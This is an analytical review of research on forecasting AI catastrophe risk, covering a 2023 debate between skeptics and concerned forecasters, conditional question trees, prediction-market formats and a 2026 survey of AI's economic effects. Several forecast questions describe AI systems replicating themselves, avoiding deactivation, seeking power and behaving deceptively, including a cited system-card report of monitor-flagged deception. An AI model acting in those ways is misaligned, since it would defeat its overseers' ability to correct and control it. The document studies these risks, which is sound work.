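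The project ran through April and May 2023. Participants debated in an online forum and held a one-to-one video call with a member of the other camp every two weeks. Together with the researchers, they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. They spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of these, and about an hour each on four.

| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
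|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The skeptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's median fell by a fifth, but the skeptics' mean also fell. The most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant ended only 0.4 percentage points apart.

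Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, credited the response of governments and the public to AI in the weeks after GPT-4's release. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. The study had no comparison group of people who followed the same news without joining the project, so the collaboration may have contributed little to even this modest convergence.

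The researchers considered four explanations for the gap. The camps might misunderstand each other, expect different events by 2030, expect different events in the longer run, or disagree about matters well beyond AI.

### Did the camps understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants named the three best arguments on each side. Members of both camps said the skeptics' case was that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. They also named rapid progress in AI, the difficulty of aligning it with human goals, and developers' incentives to be careless as arguments for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the gap between the camps.

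The summaries did not match completely. The first argument on the concerned group's own list was that humanity's survival would itself require many things to go right. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version omitted this argument. The concerned group's version of the skeptics' case also has no heading for two of the skeptics' points, that 2100 is too soon and that there is little reason to be confident AIs will want to harm large numbers of people, though a few individual answers touched on them. These omissions are important because the researchers name AI's timing and its likely goals among the main sources of disagreement.

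The researchers also judged the match themselves. A stricter test would have each camp grade unsigned summaries of its position, some written by its own members and some by opponents, to see whether it could tell them apart. The report calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

### What each camp could learn by 2030

If the camps disagreed about catastrophe because they expected different things in the next few years, they would agree once they assumed the same near-term events. The table gives each group's medians for some of the possible cruxes, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

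| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find specified dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
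| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned camp accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |

The camps had very different expectations for 2030, but none of these events would bring their medians together. Even if alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) were solved, the concerned camp's median would be 20 times the skeptics'. Some of their largest disagreements also had no bearing on catastrophe. The camps were 70 points apart on mandatory testing, but the median forecaster in each camp expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from the answer.

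The two camps' best cruxes differed because their forecasts depended on different doubts. Many skeptics thought extinction unlikely because it is hard to kill everyone and because AIs might not seek power. These skeptics would learn most from progress in lethal technologies, or from an AI that autonomously swayed an election. The concerned participants were more worried that nobody would learn to control an advanced AI's goals, so news about alignment mattered more to them. Both camps gave alignment a 5% chance of being solved, but only the concerned group would change its forecast if that happened.

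Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. Of the nine skeptics who considered whether alignment researchers would change their minds, seven would not change their own views at all in response. One skeptic, Gus, said these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so their reasons for changing their minds would matter more than the change itself. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that strong new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a research funder much because it leaves open what the evidence would be.

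Economic growth was a poor crux for a different reason. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. But participants disagreed, even within each camp, about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some saw such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. The median forecaster in each camp expected to learn nothing from a smaller question, whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

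### The question about evaluators

The strongest crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization would conclude by December 31, 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being deactivated when operating "in the wild".

This question would reduce disagreement more than any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, counting both its ten-minute and hour-long versions. The next best question came first for only seven pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should cut the difference between the forecasts of the median pair, Blake and Yael, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

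Some pairs would converge more. Flint, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 1.1%, and Riley put it at 30%. Flint gave the evaluators a 1% chance of finding these abilities, while Riley gave them 55%. If the evaluators don't find them, Riley would drop to 23.9% and Flint would stay at 1.1%. The researchers' method of combining the two estimates gives a 10% chance that the evaluators will find these abilities, so the expected difference between the two forecasts of catastrophe falls from 28.9 percentage points to 23.9. For many other pairs, the answer would make no difference, and a few pairs would end up further apart.

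Most of the expected narrowing comes from a negative answer, which would reassure the concerned camp that years of progress had passed without these abilities appearing. The crux is awkward to follow before the deadline because a negative answer can come only at the end of 2030, and a positive one, which could come sooner, would widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael.

The concerned participants disagreed about whether a positive answer would be bad news. Xander would add ten points to the risk because dangerous AI would be closer. Zoe would be slightly less worried because revealing such behavior would mean evaluators were doing their work well. James, a skeptic, doubted that the finding would mean much, because the models might have the abilities "only barely", a positive answer wouldn't require them to harm anyone, and people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards.

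The question stays open until the deadline unless an evaluator reaches the specified conclusion first. A model that escapes from one test environment, or hides from its operators for a while, would not meet the criteria on its own, because the conclusion has to cover all three abilities. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a detailed criterion, apparently for this question, was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers.

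A negative answer could be ambiguous too. The question depends on what evaluators conclude, so the answer could be no because the models lack the abilities, or because nobody tested the strongest models thoroughly. The concerned camp would have much less reason to relax in the second case.

### A longer horizon and a wider set of harms

The camps agreed that AI would become very capable this century. The skeptics' median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said "never".

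Skeptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Important tasks might still need people even after AI had mastered most of them, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems. Skeptics gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Concerned participants answered that an AI wouldn't need robots if it could act through computer systems or persuade, bribe or blackmail people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research.

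At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of harms from AI, including extinction, a population decline of more than half, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Outcome | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 19.9 points |
| Any of the wider harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27.4 points |
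| Any of the wider harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The wider definition of harm removes most of the gap when it is measured as a ratio, but increases it in percentage points. Only the longer horizon reduces the percentage-point gap.

Both changes raise the skeptics' forecasts because many skeptics thought AI could do severe damage without killing everyone, and expected the most dangerous systems to arrive later. Their median was 4% for a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI before 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. But they gave a 0.02% chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by then, while the concerned group gave 12%. Even for an AI disaster that kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so the groups disagree about more than whether a few people would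 survive.

The 30% figure for the skeptics is less reliable than it seems. Their medians for the wider harms were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% from 2200 to 3023, which add up to 39.6%. A group's medians for separate periods don't have to add up to its median for the whole span, but if they did, the skeptics would be about level with the concerned group, whose three medians add up to 39%. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts a thousand years ahead, and two camps can reach similar totals for unrelated reasons.

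The camps also disagreed about what goals advanced AIs would have. Skeptics argued that only a small share of possible goals would benefit from killing everyone, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways to achieve most things. Concerned participants argued that an AI with almost any goal could use the resources people depend on, or see people as a threat to its plans. They added that a system trained to pursue a safe goal might pursue a different one in unfamiliar circumstances.

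### Two ways of reasoning about the future

Teshi, a concerned participant, named two styles of argument used throughout the debate. Reasoning by "default-success" means counting the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while reasoning by "default-failure" means counting the things that must go right for it to survive. Soares had raised the same problem about Carlsmith's six premises.

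Rosenberg and colleagues see this as part of a wider difference in worldview. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fate of less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would end a species hundreds of thousands of years old, while the concerned participants applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter than they are.

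The study didn't test this explanation directly, and some readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed it. One argued that a preference for theoretical arguments counts as a worldview only if the concerned participants apply it to other subjects. If they use it only for AI, it may be special pleading. Another suggested that the preference comes from the position the concerned participants have to defend, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why the future will be different, while a skeptic can point to the historical record. A third accepted this but thought it was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader considered the arguments' failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters strong evidence against them.

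The researchers could test the first two objections by asking the same 22 people about several unrelated disputes, in some of which theory favors caution and in others optimism. If the concerned participants trusted theory only when it favored caution, as their view of AI does, the worldview explanation would look much weaker.

### A failed method or a successful diagnosis?

The collaboration persuaded neither camp, but it may still have found out why they disagree. How much it found out depends on who took part, how hard they worked and how well they could predict their own reactions.

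The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the most the researchers would pay for, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics also received a reading list on AI risk and could attend three question-and-answer sessions with experts. Their low forecasts are therefore hard to attribute to a lack of exposure to the arguments for concern. It is less clear how the concerned camp would have responded to 80 hours of work and similar readings and sessions on the skeptics' arguments.

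Recruitment is a second limit. Referrals from one funder and its professional circle may have brought in people who have more in common than their forecasts, such as which authorities they trust. With only 11 people in each camp, inviting a few different people could have changed which cruxes ranked highest. Participants also disagreed so much within each camp that Rosenberg and colleagues think they may have measured many views of AI risk, not just two.

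Participants also seem to have misjudged how they would respond to events. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned camp's median probability of catastrophe was 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When the researchers asked for an hour's thought, the median was 17%, which turned the event from one of the camp's most worrying signs into a mildly reassuring one. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

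During the eight weeks, the gap between the camps' medians shrank by 5 points. The researchers expected that, by 2030, the answer to the evaluators question would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael by about a quarter of that. Forecasts conditional on single, precisely defined events may miss much of what changes people's minds, though one unusual spring isn't enough evidence to conclude that the crux scores are too low.

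The finding that near-term events explain little of the gap has a similar weakness. The researchers scored each question on its own and did not ask what would happen if several of the events occurred together. A skeptic who would dismiss one alarming result might react very differently if, in the same decade, an evaluation gave alarming results, an AI wrote better AI without permission, and an election was manipulated. The researchers suggest that no single question is likely to bring together people who disagree this much, because if one could, they would already disagree less. But this isn't a general rule, since in the researchers' own example, one answer about economic growth would almost eliminate Alice and Bob's disagreement about extinction.

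The study's most useful finding is therefore about the long run. These skeptics expected powerful AI this century and considerable harm eventually, which is good evidence that they did not simply dismiss the danger. The psychologists who disagreed about minority faces moved closer to agreement after running experiments together, but the two camps on AI risk had no new data to react to, and most of the evidence they chose will not be available until 2030.

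### What the first accuracy results add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* presents the tournament's first results, released in September 2025 and covering the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Both groups in the dispute had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

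| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved unusually fast, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor.

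The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts' estimates were further off. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

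The results do not favor either camp on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of existential risk. This is a weak test, because many of the resolved questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The dispute over AI is largely about whether a trend will break, which these questions hardly test. The tournament's groups also only roughly match the 2023 camps, because the 2023 skeptics were a small selection of tournament participants and the researchers recruited the concerned camp separately.

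Faster progress may not bring the camps together either. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve certain novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the skeptics' was 20%. If AI did solve them, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. These were also the two camps' overall median forecasts of catastrophe at the end of the project.

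The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, as do most of the 2023 cruxes. One of the tournament questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much we should trust a camp's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right.

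## Conditional question trees

The two camps on AI risk found their cruxes through eight weeks of debate. McCaslin and colleagues tried a quicker method, using one-hour interviews with individual experts to produce short conditional trees. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and co-author of the study, had earlier proposed "Bayesian question clusters", which are groups of small questions that resolve soon and whose answers together shift the odds on a big question that nobody can score for years. A conditional tree arranges such questions in branches.

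### From an interview to a tree

The interviewer starts by asking for the expert's forecast on the ultimate question, here human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The expert then brainstorms events that are at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that forecast a lot. The expert picks the best event, or joins several with "and" or "or", and forecasts extinction again, assuming it happens.

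They repeat this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, each time assuming that the earlier events have happened. The 10% minimum can apply to an event's probability given those earlier events, so three events that each just meet it would have only a 0.1% chance of all happening. Most interviews followed a single path of rising risk and left the other branches blank. Experts who already gave extinction a very high probability sometimes looked for reassuring events instead.

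The interviewers found that experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than more likely but duller ones. The interviewers also regretted not asking how likely each event was, since an event's value of information depends on its probability.

Question writers then turn each event into a question that a stranger could resolve. One expert imagined AI systems shutting many people out of control over their own lives, followed by an inadequate response. The resulting question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems do any of several things, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. The writers also adjusted thresholds to make the answer less predictable. Another expert proposed an event in which the heads of safety teams put the chance of extinction from an AI trained with existing methods at 95%, and the writers lowered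 this to a median above 50%.

Forecasters next estimate how likely each event is and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Analysts score the questions by percentage of maximum (POM), the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer should remove. A full tree also requires forecasts for every combination of answers to the best questions. The researchers requested these forecasts only from the superforecasters.

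### The 2024 case study

The team drew 75 questions from interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers chose 13 for a longer survey, which allowed about 20 minutes per question, and added ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven concerned experts each rated a random selection from a shorter list, so each question they saw got only four to six expert answers. On average, the experts put the probability of extinction at 16.8%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

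The table shows average POM scores for some of the questions.

| Question (shortened) | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the global response is inadequate | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, travel, their money or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
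| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and affordable | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| *Platform:* OpenAI says it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
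| *Platform:* A machine matches human experts on a broad test | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Nine of the 13 tree questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions, according to the superforecasters' ratings. Among questions resolving by 2030, tree questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was 11, but the difference was not statistically significant.

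This comparison favored the trees because most of their questions had passed a filter that selected for high scores. The researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people on forecasting sites mostly write questions that interest them for their own sake. As a check, the researchers included two tree questions drawn at random from those ranked in the bottom half. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the leading platform questions. Some of the trees' advantage may therefore come from the filter rather than the interviews. Filtering a large set of platform questions in the same way would be a fairer test.

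Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about alignment. The experts found questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative (an average score of 5.9%) than those for 2030 (0.63%). This fits the earlier finding that events before 2030 explain little of the disagreement between the camps.

The two groups would update in opposite directions on the question about aligned AGI. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, experts would on average multiply their forecasts of extinction by 1.5, and superforecasters by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind. The answer would be the same whether dangerous AGI existed or nobody had built AGI, so a better tree would start with whether AGI exists and put the question of its alignment on the next branch.

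### Following a branch

The experts' published diagram starts from an average forecast of about 17%. One branch concerns whether, by 2050, developers will try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking, copying itself or taking over a bank account. The experts gave this a 54% chance. On average, they would multiply their forecasts by 1.4 if it happened and by 0.6 if it didn't:

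- If it happens: 17% × 1.4 = 23.8%
- If it doesn't: 17% × 0.6 = 10.2%

Weighting the two results by their probabilities should give back the starting forecast:

0.54 × 23.8% + 0.46 × 10.2% ≈ 17.5%

The small difference comes from rounding and from averaging different people's answers.

The diagram has only one step per branch because the experts didn't forecast combinations of events. Seven superforecasters forecast the 16 possible combinations of answers to four questions. In a simplified version with two questions, they gave a 2.82% chance that experts will consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and AI will cause mass deaths with an inadequate response. If both happened, they put the chance of extinction at 6.21%, compared with 0.94% overall. Multiplying 2.82% by 6.21% gives about 0.18 percentage points, so this combination, though very unlikely, accounts for nearly a fifth of the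 group's overall extinction risk.

Their starting point had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, mainly because one superforecaster had gone from 1% to 4.2% since the first survey. The rest of that group's tree therefore also depends heavily on that one person.

### Why average updates and average scores differ

For the question about people shut out of voting or their money, the superforecasters' average probability was 16%, and their average update was a 13-fold increase in extinction risk. Nobody could coherently hold both views, because a 16% chance of a 13-fold increase would alone contribute about twice that person's whole forecast of extinction risk.

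The averages combine two very different kinds of answer. One forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their forecast of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of that forecaster's total risk depended on this event, so the question scored 25% of the maximum. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18% and would hardly change their forecasts if it happened. Their average score was about 0.5%, but the first forecaster's score raised the group average to 3.55%.

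A large average update also doesn't guarantee a high score. Experts would on average multiply their forecasts by 4.2 if AI spending were high, alignment looked hard and politicians paid little attention, but they gave this combination only a 19% chance. The aligned AGI question scored higher despite a much smaller average update. Experts considered its two answers almost equally likely, and the score also counts what people would learn from a "no".

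McCaslin and colleagues keep outliers in their averages because, in a group of eight, one unusual answer may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a good reason to publish the outlier's answer separately, but not to treat the average as the group's view. The same forecaster's score for this question had been 1.8% in the one-minute survey two months earlier. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's scores in the two surveys was only 0.03. The question about deep learning revenue received a score of zero from every respondent in the one-minute survey but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer one.

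The extra time and some rewording may explain part of this. The correlation for the 2050 and 2070 questions was 0.99, though the most extreme answers probably account for much of it. None of the differences between questions' average scores was statistically significant in either group, so the order in the table above is only rough.

### Cost, branches and overlapping signs

The method is labor-intensive. Eight people wrote and revised the questions, and experts who were happy to give an hour-long interview were much less willing to rate questions afterward. The researchers relied on colleagues who knew the experts' views well to choose questions for the experts' survey, but these colleagues predicted the experts' ratings of the 2030 questions poorly. One of the two randomly chosen questions, about AI systems buying goods on their own, ranked second among the 2030 questions in the experts'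 ratings. McCaslin and colleagues recommend fully writing up only one or two questions per interview in future.

Every additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches. The superforecasters' four questions required 16 probabilities for the combinations and 16 forecasts of extinction. Ten questions would require 1,024 of each. In practice, researchers have to leave out most branches or assume that some questions don't affect one another.

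That assumption can be badly wrong because warning signs overlap. When considered separately, the superforecasters' four questions had average updates of about 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9. Multiplied together, these would raise the risk of extinction about 1,400-fold, taking a forecast of 0.25% well above 100%. When the superforecasters considered all four events together, their answers implied a 10.7-fold increase. The outlier inflates the 1,400-fold figure, but the events also share causes. Someone who already knows that AI killed a million people will learn less from hearing that developers once had to disable a power-seeking system.

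### A condition is not a cause

A reader of the online summary by McCaslin and colleagues was surprised that experts would be more worried if AI shut people out of voting or their money. Such an event might show that AI is dangerous, but it could also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. Avital Morris, one of the authors, replied that very few experts had answered and that they may not have expected such an incident to provoke a useful reaction. She added that the concerned camp in the study of two camps did expect larger disasters to provoke one.

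The answer is even harder to interpret because the question changed during writing. The expert who proposed the event had specified an insufficient response, but the written question doesn't mention the response. Forecasters had to imagine one, and each may have imagined it differently.

A conditional forecast reflects what the condition would reveal as well as what it would cause, as in the earlier example of strict AI rules. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high levels of it die less often, partly because they tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A good forecaster should therefore predict a lower risk of death for someone with high vitamin D, even if the vitamin does nothing. The essay criticizes futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by comparing market forecasts conditional on each one.

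Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and people will flip it only if they first learn that it has two heads. If they flip it, the chance of heads is 100%, but someone who flips it without looking has a 50% chance of heads. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a user who set up markets on two coins to test a similar thought experiment. The conditional price of one coin soon rose to about 90%, which did not reflect the effect of choosing that coin.

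This matters less for a tree of warning signs, since McCaslin and colleagues never required the links to be causal. A high thermometer reading indicates a fever without causing it. But a policymaker choosing between actions needs to know what each one would cause. *Predictions as Public Works Project*, an essay about Metaculus, considers asking forecasters directly for the causal impact of an action. Nobody could resolve such a question, because people can observe what happens with the action or without it, but not both.

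### Conditional questions on forecasting sites

Metaculus has offered "conditional pairs" since February 2023. Each pair joins two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child, and users forecast the child under both answers to the parent. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024. Users gave a 56% chance that the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion if Bing reached that share and a 44% chance if it didn't.

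Once the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast for the branch that didn't happen and scores only the other one. This is fair to forecasters but gives them little reason to work on unlikely branches. The superforecaster who gave an event a 0.5% chance could expect a score for the 100-fold update in only one of 200 such cases. Even then, the child question would stay open until 2100, and no forecaster would be alive to receive a score if the answer was "yes".

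McCaslin and colleagues found little evidence on whether people are good at this kind of forecasting, but shorter questions can at least test it. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* released about one conditional question a week for 14 months, up to the end of 2024, and forecasters predicted both branches of each. Metaculus has also extended the format so that the child can be a quantity, and forecasters give a full probability distribution for each branch, though the parent still has to be a yes-or-no question.

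Markets usually cancel conditional bets if the condition isn't met. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes letting people bet on combinations of the condition and the outcome. Suppose the price of "condition and catastrophe" is 2% and the price of "condition without catastrophe" is 8%. These prices imply a 10% chance that the condition occurs, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does. One of the four possible combinations always happens, so every bet pays out or loses. However, the 20% still doesn't measure how much the condition affects the chance of catastrophe.

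### Building trees with language models

Language models could reduce the effort that several steps require. The studies of machine-written cruxes described earlier already use such models to propose questions. *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* presents software that lets users draw a map of linked forecasts and uses AI to help write the questions.

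A 2026 contest tested whether links between questions improve a bot's forecasts. Metaculus had introduced "question links" as an experimental feature in August 2025. Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tree study, announced the contest in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* (2026). Each participant who linked questions got a bot that used their links to make daily forecasts. When the bot changed its forecast on one question, it took that change into account when forecasting the linked questions. Prizes depended on how well each bot did against a similar bot with no links.

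This is a better test of a network than its creator's opinion of it, because the questions resolve within months and the comparison bot shows what the links add. It doesn't show whether the approach would work for a question about 2100. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* also reports that professional forecasters beat the bots in a tournament from January to April 2026.

A language model could easily fill in all 1,024 branches of a ten-question tree, but the tree would then contain the model's forecasts rather than a camp's. Having each expert correct the model's draft, especially the branches that affect the total most, would keep the expert's views in the tree. Experts should give their own starting forecasts before they see the draft, so that it doesn't influence those forecasts.

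### The 2030 questions so far

The answer to one of the tree questions, about deceptive AI, is probably already "yes". The study's short summary of the question describes a costly incident after which developers or experts conclude that a leading lab's system behaved deceptively. But the full text lists three ways to reach a "yes", and one requires only that a top lab publicly report deceptive behavior by an advanced system it created. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model reported that a monitor had flagged a small share of the model's answers as deceptive, which seems to meet that condition.

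Superforecasters had given a 32% chance that the answer to this question would be "yes", and expected on average to triple their forecasts of extinction if it was. Experts had given it a 66% chance and expected to change their forecasts very little. Someone who had pictured an expensive accident has little reason to triple their forecast because of a paragraph in a technical document. The question may have resolved without the event that made it seem informative. Separate questions for the three routes would have avoided this.

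The best-scoring platform question has a different problem. It resolves "yes" if OpenAI announces by June 30, 2027 that it has solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, a goal the company set in July 2023. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. A "no" will now be weaker evidence about how hard alignment is, because it could reflect the company's change of plan instead.

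Other questions are harder to settle early. The question about deep learning revenue resolves "yes" only if at least one of four market research firms reports that revenue doubled over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, so rapid growth now makes a "yes" more likely but can't guarantee it. The question about an AI arms race depends partly on investment and company values in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues have posted several of the most informative questions on Metaculus and Manifold, where anyone can follow how the forecasts change before the deadline. These include the questions about revenue and about people being shut out of voting or their money.

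## Forecasts conditional on a shared scenario

The branches of a conditional tree multiply quickly, and trees built with different experts contain different events. A survey can avoid both problems by giving every respondent the same few predefined scenarios. Respondents then say how likely each scenario is and what would follow from it. If two economists forecast different growth rates, their answers show whether they expect different technology or expect the same technology to have different effects. Better tests of AI systems might help with the first dispute, while the second needs research on how businesses adopt new tools.

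### Splitting disagreement into its sources

The table shows two invented pairs of economists. They consider two scenarios for AI, rapid progress and anything slower.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 10% | 2% | 4.0% |
| B | 25% | 4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| C | 40% | 7% | 2% | 4.0% |
| D | 10% | 7% | 2% | 2.5% |

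A and B agree about AI progress but disagree about the effect rapid progress would have on growth. C and D differ only on how likely rapid progress is. Both pairs give the same overall forecasts, so researchers who asked only for those could not tell the pairs apart.

A variance decomposition measures the difference. Imagine picking one economist from a pair at random, picking a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and then drawing a growth rate from that economist's distribution for the scenario. The variance of the results has four parts:

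- Uncertainty about growth within a scenario is the average variance of the economists' own distributions.
- Disagreement about effects is the variance between the economists' average forecasts within a scenario, weighted by how likely the scenario is.
- Uncertainty about progress is the squared gap between the two scenarios' average growth rates, times the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is an economist's probability of rapid progress.
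- Disagreement about progress is the same squared gap times the variance of *p*.

The averages within a scenario give more weight to economists who consider it likely. In both pairs, growth averages 7% with rapid progress and 2% without, a gap of 5 points. A's and B's forecasts for rapid progress each lie 3 points from the average, so their disagreement about effects is

0.25 × 3² = 2.25

C's and D's probabilities each lie 0.15 from their average, so their disagreement about progress is

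5² × 0.15² ≈ 0.56

If every distribution within a scenario has a standard deviation of 1 point, the full results are as follows.

| Source of variance | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uncertainty about progress | 4.69 | 4.13 |
| Disagreement about effects | 2.25 | 0 |
| Disagreement about progress | 0 | 0.56 |
| Total | 7.94 | 5.69 |

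Disagreement makes up 28% of the total for A and B but only 10% for C and D, even though the overall forecasts are 1.5 points apart in both pairs. The method therefore weights the two kinds of disagreement unequally. A and B's six-point dispute shrinks to 1.5 points in their overall forecasts because they give rapid progress only a 25% chance. The decomposition squares the six points before multiplying by 25%, so the dispute counts for more than it would if the multiplication came first.

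### The 2026 study of AI and the American economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, applied this method to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts. Only two of the 69 economists came from their list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. They weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those they had invited.

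| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days, and driving anywhere people can drive | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, including years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

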